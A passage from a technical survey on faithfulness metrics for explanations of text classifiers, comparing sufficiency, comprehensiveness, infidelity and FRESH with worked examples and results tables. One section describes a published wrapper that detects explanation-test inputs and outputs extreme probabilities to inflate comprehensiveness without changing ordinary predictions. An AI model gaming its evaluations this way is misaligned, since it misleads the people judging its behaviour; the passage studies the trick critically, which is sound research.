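| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1, 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2, 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3, 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Infidelity is computed here by deleting one feature at a time, each with equal probability. The attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) exactly matches the four drops in the model's output, so its error is zero. It is the leave-one-out explanation, and by Yeh and colleagues' result no attribution could have lower infidelity. The attribution (2, 4, 3, 1) has errors of 10, 1, 1 and 0, whose squares sum to 102 and average 25.5. For (2, 1, 4, 3), the errors are 10, 2, 2 and 2, whose squares sum to 112 and average 28.

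Sufficiency is the drop from the full score of 20 when the model keeps only the rationale, so a smaller drop is better. Features 1 and 2 alone score 1, a drop of 19. Features 3 and 4 score 6, a drop of 14, and features 2 and 3 do best with a score of 7, a drop of 13. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the rationale is removed, so a larger drop is better. Removing features 1 and 2 leaves features 3 and 4, which score 6, a drop of 14. Removing features 2 and 3 lowers the score to 5, a drop of 15. The best rationale on this test is features 3 and 4, whose removal lowers the score to 1, a drop of 19.

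This result involves no training, sampling or estimation, so noise plays no part and running the tests again or on more data would give the same numbers. The score function is monotone, which means that adding a feature never lowers the score. The reversals therefore do not depend on features that count against the prediction, or on a model that grows more confident as it loses evidence. They also do not depend on scale, because dividing the scores and attributions by 20 turns the scores into valid probabilities without changing any ranking.

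The reversals arise because the tests use different entries in the table of scores. To rank the second attribution against the third, sufficiency compares the 7 for features 2 and 3 with the 6 for features 3 and 4. Comprehensiveness compares the 5 for features 1 and 4 with the 1 for features 1 and 2. Monotonicity only prevents a pair from scoring more than a larger set that contains it, so it does not connect these two comparisons. Infidelity uses neither comparison, because it never removes more than one feature. Feature 1 is worth 12 when the other three are present, but features 1 and 2 alone score only 1, which single deletions cannot reveal.

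The features in these scores do nothing alone and a great deal together, which a critic might call contrived. Some interaction of this kind is necessary for sufficiency and comprehensiveness to conflict, because the two always agree when the score is a plain sum of the features' contributions. Infidelity can conflict with both even on a plain sum. If three features contribute 3, 2 and 1, the attribution (30, 20, 10) puts them in the right order and so selects the best single feature. The attribution (2, 3, 1) selects the wrong feature, but its infidelity is far lower because its numbers are much closer to the true contributions. The conflict in this case is over whether to treat an attribution as more than a ranking.

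### Reversals on trained models

DeYoung and colleagues' two tests sometimes rank methods in opposite orders, although they do not discuss this. They scored tokens by attention, gradients, LIME and at random, and averaged each test over the five lengths. On long film reviews, gradients did better than attention on comprehensiveness (0.142 against 0.129) but worse on sufficiency, where lower is better (0.112 against 0.097). The order of gradients and attention differed between the tests on five of the seven datasets. On one of the five, which asks whether a text supports or refutes a claim, gradients did better than random scores on comprehensiveness (0.059 against 0.034) but worse on sufficiency (0.136 against 0.122).

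These reversals are small. Attention and gradients differed in sufficiency by at most 0.015 on the five datasets, so another training run might change some of the results. The two tests also ranked the same method first on every dataset, LIME on six and gradients on the seventh.

Chan and colleagues give an example in which the winner itself changes. They trained a convolutional network, an older and simpler design than BERT, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. For the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", they compared four sets of scores for the same network and the same prediction:

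| Method | Rank by sufficiency | Rank by fraction of tokens to flip |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 4 |
| Gradient | 3 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 2 |

LIME comes last on one test and first on the other, and leave-one-out does the reverse. The sufficiency score averages over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens. In a nine-word sentence, the first four of these keep two words at most, so the test mainly measures how positively the network scores one or two words in isolation. The flip test measures how many words must be removed before the network stops classifying the rest of the sentence as positive. As with "superb" and the exclamation mark, a word can score well on one test and badly on the other.

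Chan and colleagues chose the sentence to illustrate a conflict, and they report only ranks, so the gap in sufficiency could be small. The gap on the flip test is probably not small, because that test counts whole words. If the four ranks reflect four different counts, leave-one-out needed at least three more deletions than LIME, and three words are a third of the sentence.

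## The same attribution methods judged after training and inside FRESH

The reversals so far come from tests on one fixed model. The conflict between sufficiency and FRESH is wider because FRESH trains a second model. Zhao and colleagues found this conflict while studying whether explanations remain faithful when a classifier processes texts newer than its training data.

### Eight methods and two evaluations

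The study used six English datasets with dated texts. AGNews has news items labeled by topic, X-FACT has short claims rated from true to false, and FactCheck has stories labeled as truthful or as misinformation. The other three contain Amazon reviews of digital music (AmazDigiMu), Amazon reviews of pantry goods (AmazPantry), and Yelp reviews. For each dataset, Zhao and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on texts from an earlier period and tested it on one set from the same period and two sets from later ones. For example, they trained the Yelp classifier on 8,540 reviews written before 2019, and its later test sets began in 2019 and 2021. They also trained and tested a classifier on a split that ignored dates, which makes four test sets per dataset and 24 in total.

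They scored the tokens with eight methods: attention, attention times gradient, input times gradient, integrated gradients, LIME, DeepLift, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. For the first evaluation, on the full-text model, they used a normalised sufficiency, in which higher is better:

$$\text{Suff}(R) = 1 - \max\big(0,\ s(x) - s(x^R)\big)$$

$$\text{NormSuff}(R) = \frac{\text{Suff}(R) - \text{Suff}(\emptyset)}{1 - \text{Suff}(\emptyset)}$$

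Here $\emptyset$ is an empty input. Suppose the classifier gives its predicted class a probability of 0.9 on the full text, 0.3 on the empty input and 0.6 on the rationale. The normalised score is then 0.5, because the rationale restores 0.3 of the 0.6 lost when all the text is removed. Normalised comprehensiveness divides the drop in probability from removing the rationale by the same total loss. Zhao and colleagues averaged both scores over the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, then divided by the score of a random ranking. A ratio below 1 means a method did worse than the random ranking.

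For the second evaluation, they trained FRESH classifiers on the top 20% of tokens and measured macro F1, averaged over five training runs. They tested only three of the eight methods this way: attention times gradient, which they describe as the most faithful; input times gradient, which was close to average; and DeepLift, which they call the least faithful. Calling DeepLift the least faithful slightly overstates the result, since some other method had lower sufficiency on 16 of the 24 test sets.

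FRESH took its token scores from the same full-text model, so DeepLift's top 20% of a text is the same in both evaluations, and only DeepLift's rank among the methods changes.

### DeepLift overtakes input times gradient

The table gives results for the test sets from the same period as the training texts. Sufficiency is relative to random tokens, and F1 ranges from 0 to 100.

| Dataset | Sufficiency: attention × gradient | Sufficiency: DeepLift | Sufficiency: input × gradient | FRESH F1: attention × gradient | FRESH F1: DeepLift | FRESH F1: input × gradient | Full-text F1 |
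|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 1.51 | 0.93 | 1.32 | 87.0 | 86.7 | 81.5 | 89.1 |
| X-FACT | 1.16 | 0.91 | 1.02 | 32.5 | 28.3 | 27.2 | 38.2 |
| FactCheck | 2.80 | 1.17 | 1.41 | 71.8 | 64.7 | 53.2 | 71.1 |
| AmazDigiMu | 1.31 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 63.6 | 70.9 | 51.2 | 69.3 |
| AmazPantry | 2.18 | 0.82 | 1.47 | 62.2 | 54.2 | 49.2 | 69.6 |
| Yelp | 2.16 | 1.30 | 1.38 | 56.5 | 52.2 | 43.4 | 60.3 |

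DeepLift's sufficiency was below random on AGNews. Even so, the classifier trained on the tokens DeepLift selected scored about five points higher than the one trained on tokens selected by input times gradient, and came within 2.4 points of the full-text model. On the news items from 2008, the DeepLift classifier's lead over the input times gradient classifier was about eight points.

On 22 of the 24 test sets, input times gradient beat DeepLift on sufficiency but lost to it inside FRESH. This reversal appears on 11 of the 12 test sets that match their training period and on 11 of the 12 later ones, so drift over time is not the cause. However, the 24 results are not independent, because three of each dataset's test sets share a training set. Some margins are also too small to matter, such as DeepLift's 1.1-point lead on X-FACT, which is well within the variation between training runs.

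The sufficiency and comprehensiveness results hardly conflict here. Input times gradient also beat DeepLift on comprehensiveness on all 24 test sets, so both erasure tests conflict with FRESH.

Attention times gradient looks best overall, but the two evaluations sometimes disagree about it too. It had the highest sufficiency of all eight methods on 23 test sets and the best FRESH score of the three methods on 17. DeepLift had the best FRESH score on the other seven, including all four for digital music. On the one shown in the table, DeepLift's sufficiency was about half that of random tokens, but FRESH scored 70.9 with DeepLift's tokens and 63.6 with those from attention times gradient.

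### Matching the model's predictions instead of the labels

One might object that the two evaluations use different standards. Sufficiency measures whether a rationale preserves the model's own prediction, right or wrong, while FRESH is usually scored against the correct labels. If the full-text model classifies a negative review as positive, the words that caused the error should score well on sufficiency, but a classifier given only those words may predict the wrong label.

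Zhao and colleagues ran a follow-up that removes this difference. They trained FRESH's second classifier to predict the full-text model's output from the extract, comparing it to a layperson trying to work out what the model decided. They reasoned that if sufficiency were reliable, attention times gradient should rank first, followed by input times gradient and then DeepLift.

DeepLift again did consistently better than input times gradient. On the two later Yelp test sets, the second classifier scored about 80% with DeepLift's tokens and 55% with those from input times gradient. The paper's text describes these scores as the share of reviews on which the two models agreed, but the figure's caption labels them macro F1. Agreement on FactCheck was nearly perfect in all three periods when the tokens came from attention times gradient.

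Against the correct labels, DeepLift's lead on Yelp was 6.3 points on the reviews from 2019–2020 and 8.5 points on the later ones. The change of target widened it to about 25 points in the follow-up. One likely reason is that the full-text model scored only about 60 against the correct labels. Many of those labels were hard to predict from any part of the review, so the choice of tokens could make less difference.

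### Evidence from other experiments

Two members of the team had already found a similar conflict in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022). That paper compared five attribution methods on six review datasets, some of which overlap with those in the later study. It reported sufficiency separately for each rationale length, so sufficiency can be compared with FRESH at the length FRESH used. Sufficiency here is the normalised score itself, not divided by the random score.

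| Dataset and share of tokens kept | Sufficiency: random | Sufficiency: DeepLift | Sufficiency: input × gradient | FRESH F1: DeepLift | FRESH F1: input × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 20% | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 84.4 | 76.3 |
| IMDB, 2% | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 87.2 | 59.8 |
| Yelp, 10% | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 93.6 | 70.5 |
| AmazDigiMu, 20% | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 65.8 | 51.9 |
| AmazPantry, 20% | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 67.2 | 48.6 |
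| Musical instruments (Amazon), 20% | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 69.7 | 45.6 |

DeepLift did best inside FRESH on every dataset, but it ranked behind input times gradient on sufficiency only for digital music and pantry goods. The ranking on Yelp did not reverse in this study, but it did in the later one. The Yelp task had two classes and 476,000 training reviews in this study, and five classes and 8,540 reviews in the later one. The reversal therefore seems to depend on the task and the training data as well as on the attribution methods.

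Chrysostomou and Aletras also calculated rank correlations between FRESH scores and sufficiency across the five methods. Few were significant, and they concluded that sufficiency cannot predict how well FRESH will do. That conclusion is a bit too sweeping. With only five methods, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be significant. When the training and test reviews came from the same dataset, the correlation was between 0.69 and 0.97 on four datasets. It was close to zero only on digital music and pantry goods, the two with the reversal. Even those values are uncertain, because several FRESH results for integrated gradients repeat the entries for other methods down to the standard deviation, which looks like a copying error. The comparison between DeepLift and input times gradient does not use those entries.

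Part of DeepLift's lead comes from the rule that turns scores into extracts. When Chrysostomou and Aletras kept a span of neighbouring words instead of the highest-scoring individual tokens, the lead shrank on all six datasets. On Yelp it fell from 23 points to 7, mostly because input times gradient improved from 70.5 to 81.8. This fits Kamp and colleagues' finding that some methods locate the right part of a sentence but miss the exact token, and that input times gradient often ranks punctuation highly. A classifier can learn little from a full stop alone, but a span also includes the words next to it, which may be useful.

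A search for work from 2023 to 2026 found no replication of the whole comparison. The closest result conflicts with the original finding. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) reports that FRESH did best with DeepLift and attention times gradient, which was consistent with the paper's faithfulness scores. On Yelp, the classifier trained on DeepLift's tokens scored slightly higher than the one trained on full texts (97.1 against 96.9). However, the paper did not repeat the original conditions, because it changes how classifiers are trained to make their explanations more faithful.

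*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) tests whether rationales with good sufficiency scores help a model classify better, and its results do not confirm that they do. This supports the view that sufficiency is a poor guide to what a model can learn from a rationale, but the paper does not rank attribution methods inside FRESH.

### Possible causes

Sufficiency and FRESH differ in at least five ways, any of which could reverse the order of two methods:

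1. FRESH trains a new classifier, which can learn to use the selected tokens in ways the original model never did.
2. The original model learned from whole texts and may respond erratically to a text with most of its words missing. FRESH's classifier learned from such fragments.
3. The sufficiency scores average over four rationale lengths, while FRESH uses one.
4. FRESH is normally graded against the correct labels, and sufficiency against the model's own predictions.
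5. The choice of tokens may reveal the label, and a classifier trained on the extracts can learn to exploit this.

The follow-up removes only the difference in labels. The results at matched lengths show that a reversal can occur without averaging over lengths, at least on digital music and pantry goods.

A retrained model may well depend on different inputs from the original. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) reports that replacing the five features that mattered most to an old fraud detector changed the scores of retrained detectors 72% to 77% as much as replacing the retrained detectors' own top five. Replacing the old detector's top five still had about 14 to 16 times the effect of replacing random features. An explanation of one model can therefore be informative about another without being the best explanation of it. However, these detectors used transaction data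 and were given all the features, so the result is weak evidence of how large the effect is in FRESH.

The follow-up may have made the fifth problem worse. For at least input times gradient, Zhao and colleagues computed the gradient with respect to the class that the full-text model predicted. If the choice of tokens carries information about that prediction, it directly helps a classifier that has to reproduce the prediction. One result on FactCheck is suspicious for this reason. On the split that ignores dates, FRESH scored 83.9 with a fifth of the tokens, chosen by DeepLift, while the full-text model scored 74.4 with all of them. But shortening the texts may also have removed distracting material, and the FRESH classifier trained for five passes through the data rather than three.

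The evaluations also differ in that macro F1 gives every class equal weight, while average sufficiency gives every text equal weight. In the digital music data used by Chrysostomou and Aletras, 94% of the test reviews belong to one of three classes. The other two classes therefore count for two thirds of macro F1 but only 6% of average sufficiency. A method that finds good tokens for the rare classes could do well on macro F1 and badly on sufficiency. This cannot fully explain the reversal, since the musical instrument reviews are almost as unbalanced, with 87% in one class, and show no reversal.

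### An experiment that would separate them

To find out which difference matters, researchers could give the same 20% extracts to a series of classifiers, changing one thing at a time. The first row below is ordinary sufficiency measured at a single extract length, and the last is ordinary FRESH.

| Classifier that receives the extracts | What it is graded on | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original full-text model | Probability of its original prediction | One length instead of four |
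| Original full-text model | Macro F1 in matching its original predictions | Classes instead of probabilities, with equal weight for each class |
| Model trained on whole texts and on randomly shortened ones | Macro F1 in matching the original model's predictions | Short texts are familiar |
| New classifier trained on the extracts | Macro F1 in matching the original model's predictions | The classifier can learn the habits of one attribution method |
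| New classifier trained on the extracts | Macro F1 on the correct labels | Correct labels instead of predictions |

If DeepLift overtook input times gradient as soon as the original model was familiar with short texts, that model's poor handling of fragments would be the likely cause. If DeepLift did so only after a new classifier was trained on the extracts, two explanations would remain. The new classifier might have learned what the selected words mean on their own, or it might have learned to infer the label from which words were selected. Training a classifier on only the positions of the selected tokens, with the words hidden, could detect the simplest form of the second.

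Each row should also include a result for random tokens. Zhao and colleagues compared sufficiency with a random ranking but did not report a FRESH classifier trained on random tokens. We therefore don't know whether the tokens selected by input times gradient were better for training than random ones, or how much of DeepLift's success a classifier trained on a random fifth of the text would have matched.

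### Does the reversal discredit sufficiency?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that sufficiency "cannot be trusted in asynchronous settings", where the test texts are newer than the training texts, and raise concerns about it in other settings. In their list of contributions, they go further and call it untrustworthy in both. Their argument assumes a link between the two evaluations that holds in only one direction.

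If a model keeps nearly all its confidence when it receives only the rationale, the rationale must contain enough information to recover the prediction, and a new classifier could do equally well by copying the model. But a loss of confidence doesn't show that the information is missing, because the model may be unable to use it in that form.

In an extreme case, sufficiency and FRESH can rank two attribution methods in opposite orders. Suppose a model sorts film reviews into two equally common classes and always gives its prediction a probability of 0.9. When it receives only the tokens chosen by method A, that probability always falls to 0.4, so the model switches to the other class. Method B selects "the" and a full stop from every review, and the probability falls to 0.5. B has better sufficiency because the probability drops by 0.4 rather than 0.5. But a new classifier trained on A's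 tokens could match every original prediction by learning to reverse the answers the model gives on those tokens, while one trained on B's tokens could only guess. A real model is unlikely to switch classes so consistently, but both measurements in the example are correct.

DeepLift's results are compatible with this one-way link, since low sufficiency does not rule out good performance inside FRESH. The results for input times gradient are also compatible, because a score above random is not necessarily high. In the earlier study, its sufficiency on pantry reviews was 0.30, barely above the 0.27 for random tokens, on a scale where 1 means the model loses no confidence. Attention times gradient scored 0.63 there and also did well inside FRESH. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* similarly notes that researchers use sufficiency to rank attribution methods, although it is unclear what a high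 or low score means in absolute terms.

If the reversal discredited sufficiency, it would also discredit comprehensiveness, because both ranked input times gradient above DeepLift. Someone who trusted the erasure tests could use the same data to argue that FRESH is a bad test of faithfulness. The disagreement alone does not show that either kind of test is wrong.

The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that sufficiency does not reliably measure how much information a set of tokens contains about the label or the model's prediction. Developers should therefore not use sufficiency to choose training tokens for FRESH. A high FRESH score also does not show that the original model relied on those tokens.

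DeepLift's below-random scores still need an explanation. On pantry reviews, a new classifier trained on its tokens reached an F1 of 67.2, only three points below the full-text model. Yet the original model recovered less of its confidence from those tokens than from the same number of random words. Either the words themselves carry the sentiment and the original model responds badly to them without the rest of the review, or they don't and the new classifier learned something from how DeepLift chose them.

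## When shortened inputs no longer resemble the training data

The classifier that did so badly with DeepLift's tokens on pantry reviews was trained on whole reviews, and nothing in that training determined what it should output when most of a review's words are missing. An erasure test uses the output on such a fragment as evidence of how much the model relied on particular words in the full text. But that output may depend largely on how the model responds to out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike its training data.

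### What determines the output on a fragment

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, illustrate the problem with a BERT model that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To score the word "superb", an erasure test replaces it with BERT's mask token, a placeholder for a missing word, and measures how far the probability of "positive" falls. If this probability is 0.95 for "superb" and 0.60 for the mask token, the word's importance is 0.35. A second model with different random starting values might also give "superb" 0.95 but give the mask token 0.20, so the word's importance would be 0.75. The dictionary doesn't contain the mask token, so neither model learned its output for that token from the data. The scores therefore differ even though both models learned the same thing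 about "superb".

A common complaint about erasure tests is that they can't distinguish whether the output changed because information was removed or because the input became strange. The same complaint motivates the retraining test ROAR. Hase and colleagues think it needs a stronger argument, because replacing the words is the only change made to a single trained model's input, so the replacement caused the drop. How the output would have changed if fragments had been familiar is a question about a different model, trained on different data.

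Their own objection builds on Jacovi and Goldberg's idea that an explanation is misaligned when it communicates something other than what people take it to mean. People expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data about whether a word is evidence for a class. On unfamiliar inputs, the score also reflects random starting values and training settings. A sufficiency score can therefore correctly measure the model's behavior and still mislead readers.

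The method of removing words also affects the model's accuracy. Hase and colleagues removed the same random tokens in five different ways and measured how accurate BERT and RoBERTa remained. Accuracy fell least when they inserted the mask token or blocked the network's attention to the removed positions. On film-review sentences, BERT was up to 10 points less accurate when they set the removed tokens' embeddings to zero than when they inserted the mask token. Filling the gaps with likely words from a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option. Hase and colleagues use accuracy as a proxy for how familiar the altered texts are to the model, which is questionable when a language model fills the gaps, since fluent substitutes can introduce misleading evidence. Still, two researchers who test the same rationale on the same model can get different sufficiency scores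 just because one inserts mask tokens and the other sets the embeddings to zero.

### Scores that rise on unfamiliar reviews

Chrysostomou and Aletras trained BERT classifiers on one set of reviews and tested them, without further training, on two others. In many cases, erasure scores rose on the unfamiliar domains, although the researchers had expected them to fall. If the tests measured only the quality of explanations, the scores probably should have fallen. The table gives normalised sufficiency, where higher is better, for a classifier trained on Yelp reviews.

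| Test texts | Attention × gradient | Random tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Attention times gradient gets its highest raw scores on SST, but random tokens also score much higher there, and the method's lead over them is the smallest of the three. In another pairing, with a classifier trained on reviews of musical instruments and tested on reviews of pantry goods, random tokens scored 0.27 on comprehensiveness, the same as input times gradient and higher than DeepLift (0.25) and attention (0.22).

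Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore recommend that researchers trust an attribution method on unfamiliar domains only if it beats random scores, and treat a larger lead as a sign of greater faithfulness. This comparison takes little computation and is clearly better than reading the raw numbers. It corrects for the model's general reaction to fragments, but not for reactions that depend on which tokens are left. A method may beat randomly chosen tokens because it leaves fragments to which the model reacts oddly.

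### How to inflate the scores

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, exploited reactions of this kind on purpose. They put a wrapper around an ordinary classifier and its attribution method. The wrapper contains a case detector, a second BERT model that learns to distinguish whole texts from rationales and from texts whose rationale is missing. For the fragments, it also learns to guess which class the classifier predicted for the full text. The wrapper then chooses what to output:

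- For a whole text, it passes on the classifier's ordinary output.
- For a rationale from a text classified as "positive", it outputs "positive" with probability 1.
- For the remainder of such a text, it outputs "positive" with probability 0.

In their illustration, a classifier gives the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." a 0.7 probability of being positive. The probability falls to 0.4 when the rationale is removed, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. The wrapper changes the 0.4 to 0, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7, the highest value possible for this review.

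They tested the wrapper on long film reviews, with the top 10% of tokens as the rationale. The table gives sufficiency as a drop in probability, so lower is better. The paper reports it with the opposite sign.

| Source of the token scores | Comprehensiveness, ordinary | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sufficiency, ordinary | Sufficiency, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
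| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

Classification F1 stayed at 92.4, and the rationales for whole reviews did not change. Yet random rationales for the wrapped classifier scored far higher on comprehensiveness than LIME's rationales for the ordinary one. Attention rose from last to first among the three real methods. Sufficiency changed less because the ordinary classifier was already confident given only the rationale, which left little room for improvement.

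The trick works because a model's predictions on whole texts place no limit on what it does with fragments. Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness makes this plain:

$$\big[s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})\big] - \big[s(x) - s(x^R)\big] = s(x^R) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

The output on the actual text, $s(x)$, cancels out of the combined score, which therefore depends only on two inputs that nobody would normally give the model. Anyone who controls the model's outputs on those inputs controls the score. On the film reviews, the wrapper raised the average score from 0.14 to 0.78, out of a maximum of 1, and most of the remaining shortfall came from the detector's mistakes. Those mistakes can also affect whole texts, so the wrapper leaves ordinary predictions nearly, but not always completely, unchanged. On a dataset for checking claims, F1 fell from 90.7 to 89.2 in one configuration.

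The wrapped classifier really is a different model, and the tests describe it correctly, since it does output "positive" with certainty when it gets the rationale. But the scores still aren't evidence about whole reviews, which the wrapped system classifies exactly as before. The experiment doesn't show how often something similar happens by accident. Ordinary training doesn't build case detectors, but it leaves outputs on fragments largely unconstrained, so someone who selects models for high scores may end up selecting those that happen to react to fragments in ways that raise the scores.

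### Gentler deletions and comparable scales

One response is to keep the model and change the test. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, replaced the deletion of whole tokens with soft erasure, which randomly sets some of the numbers in each token's embedding $\mathbf{x}_i$ to zero:

$$\mathbf{x}_i' = \mathbf{x}_i \odot \mathbf{e}_i, \qquad \mathbf{e}_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q_i)$$

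Each entry of $\mathbf{e}_i$ is 1 with probability $q_i$ and 0 otherwise. If $a_i$ is the token's attribution score, soft sufficiency uses $q_i = a_i$ and soft comprehensiveness uses $q_i = 1 - a_i$. A token with a score of 0.8 keeps about 80% of its numbers in the sufficiency test and about 20% in the comprehensiveness test. Nobody has to choose a rationale length, and two methods that pick the same top tokens can still get different results if they score them differently. But the scores now have to work as probabilities, so the result depends on how each method's scores are scaled.

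To find out whether this helped, Zhao and Aletras measured how often each test scored an attribution method's explanation above a random one. The share rose from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. These are clear improvements, but from a very low base, and 0.462 is still low. Ties count as failures, though, so a share below one half doesn't necessarily mean that random explanations usually score higher. The soft tests also give conflicting results, since DeepLift had the highest share of any method on soft comprehensiveness and the lowest on soft sufficiency. The altered inputs are still odd too, because no word has an embedding with a random half of its numbers missing.

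The correction for each model's limits in *Normalized AOPC* also changes the test. It searches for the token orders that give a particular model and text the lowest and highest possible average drops, then rescales the measured drop:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

The highest possible score averaged around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and around 0.8 for one BERT model. On AGNews, the rank correlation between raw and normalised comprehensiveness was 0.90 for rankings of attribution methods but only 0.25 for rankings of models. The paper lists eleven published studies that compare models by their raw scores, including those by Hase and colleagues and by Chrysostomou and Aletras.

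Normalisation doesn't make fragments more like the training data. The search for the limits runs the model on texts full of mask tokens, so any unusual behaviour on those texts can distort the limits too. A wrapper like the one above would probably still get a high normalised score, since it brings a method's score close to the maximum that normalisation divides by.

### Teaching the model to accept fragments

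The other response is to change the model by training it on fragments as well as whole texts. Hase and colleagues do this with counterfactual training, in which each text appears twice in a batch with the same label, once whole and once with only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. Accuracy on whole texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, while accuracy on fragments rose by up to 22.9 points. The method used to remove tokens also made little difference after this training.

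The training also changed the ranking of attribution methods. On SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, Anchors beat LIME on sufficiency for ordinary models, with a smaller average drop (11.9 percentage points against 20.0). For the retrained models, LIME did better (27.1 against 31.0). Both differences are larger than the statistical uncertainty. Each method produced new rationales for the retrained models, so the rationales changed as well as the outputs. Still, the result shows that a sufficiency ranking from ordinary models need not hold for models trained on fragments.

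Many scores got worse after counterfactual training. Hase and colleagues used a simple search that tests random rationales and keeps the best. On SNLI, the rationales it found for ordinary models left them 1.5 points more confident than the full text did. After counterfactual training, the rationales it found left the models 15.4 points less confident. Comprehensiveness under the same search fell on all five datasets in their main results, by up to 24 points. They conclude that the tests are easier to satisfy when the inputs are unlike the training data, because it is easier to find a fragment that pushes the model's confidence to 0 or 1.

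Comprehensiveness may also be lower because the training changed which words the model relies on. A classifier that often loses "superb" during training has to learn to use "moving" instead. When a test later removes the most important words, the model can fall back on others, so its confidence drops less. These results can't separate this effect from the change in how the model reacts to missing words.

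Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended the idea to any number of missing tokens. In their masked fine-tuning, they leave half of each batch whole and replace a randomly chosen share of the tokens in each remaining text, between 0% and 100%, with mask tokens. RoBERTa models trained this way lost no performance on whole texts across 16 datasets. When every token is masked, only the length of the text remains, and a model should do at least as well as one that always guesses the most common class. The models trained with masking met this baseline, while ordinary fine-tuned models fell below it.

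The masks an attribution method chooses may differ from the random masks used in training, which cover few of the roughly one million possible subsets of a 20-token text. Madsen and colleagues therefore ran a statistical check on the texts that each method produced, comparing the network's internal activations with those on randomly masked texts. The inputs passed consistently only with masked fine-tuning. Passing means that the check found no sign that the inputs were unfamiliar to the network. This does not prove that they were familiar, but most earlier work had not checked at all.

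Their erasure test masks the top-ranked tokens, computes new scores for what is left, masks more, and continues until nothing remains. The new scores matter when evidence is redundant. In the three-token film review, leave-one-out gives "superb" a score of 0 while "moving" is present, but would give it 1 after "moving" has gone. A method does well if performance falls faster than under random masking. On film-review sentences, the area between the two curves was as follows, in percent:

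| Method | Sign of the scores kept | Sign ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the best masking order | 56.4 | – |
| Leave-one-out | 51.6 | 16.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 |
| Input times gradient | −3.7 | 7.1 |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that methods based on masking are the most faithful. Some of that lead comes from the test itself, which also masks tokens and so favours such methods, as Han and colleagues' results would suggest. The search optimises the test score directly. Keeping the sign of the attributions also helps a great deal, because the test can then remove only the words that support the prediction, which pushes the model towards the opposite class. When the sign is ignored, leave-one-out's lead over integrated gradients shrinks from about 20 points to 3. DeepLift is not among the nine methods in the study, so the results don't settle why it did so badly on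 pantry reviews.

### Training the explanation along with the prediction

Bassan, Gur and Eliav (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, object that random masking gives no guidance on which tokens to hide, or how many, and may hide the ones that matter. In their sufficient subset training, one network has two outputs: a prediction, and a number between 0 and 1 for every token. Tokens with a number of at least 0.5 form the rationale. The network then runs again with the other tokens replaced, and training minimises

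$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}}$$

Here $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the ordinary prediction error, $L_{\text{faith}}$ penalises the network if its second run predicts a different class from the first, and $L_{\text{card}}$ keeps the rationale short.

When mask tokens replaced the omitted text, 98% of the new method's rationales for IMDB film reviews preserved the prediction, using 29% of the text on average. Accuracy fell by 0.9 points. SIS, a post-hoc search applied to an ordinary classifier, also preserved 98% of predictions, with 23% of the text, so the new method's main advantage on this dataset is speed, taking about a millisecond per explanation instead of 15 seconds. On SNLI, the new method preserved 96% of predictions and SIS 49%, but the new method's rationales were three times as long, which makes the comparison uneven.

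*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, published by Guide Labs in August 2026, moves the change from fine-tuning to the initial training of a language model. It also turns the requirement into a definition. An attribution is faithful, relative to a chosen family of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$, if it meets two conditions:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict the effect of every intervention in the family to within $\xi$. If $\Delta\ell$ is the observed change in the model's raw score for an output and $\hat{\Delta}\ell$ the change implied by the attribution, then $|\Delta\ell - \hat{\Delta}\ell| \le \xi$.
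- **Validity:** the model's training covered the altered inputs that the interventions produce.

Under the second condition, sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores for an ordinary classifier do not establish faithfulness, however good they are. Under the definition, researchers must also state which interventions they mean. The film-review model with "superb", "moving" and an exclamation mark shows how much this choice matters. We assume that its training covered every subset of the three tokens, so that validity holds, and that the predicted change is the sum of the deleted tokens' scores.

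| Deleted tokens | Actual drop | Leave-one-out predicts | Shapley values predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adjective | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| ! | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| One adjective and ! | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
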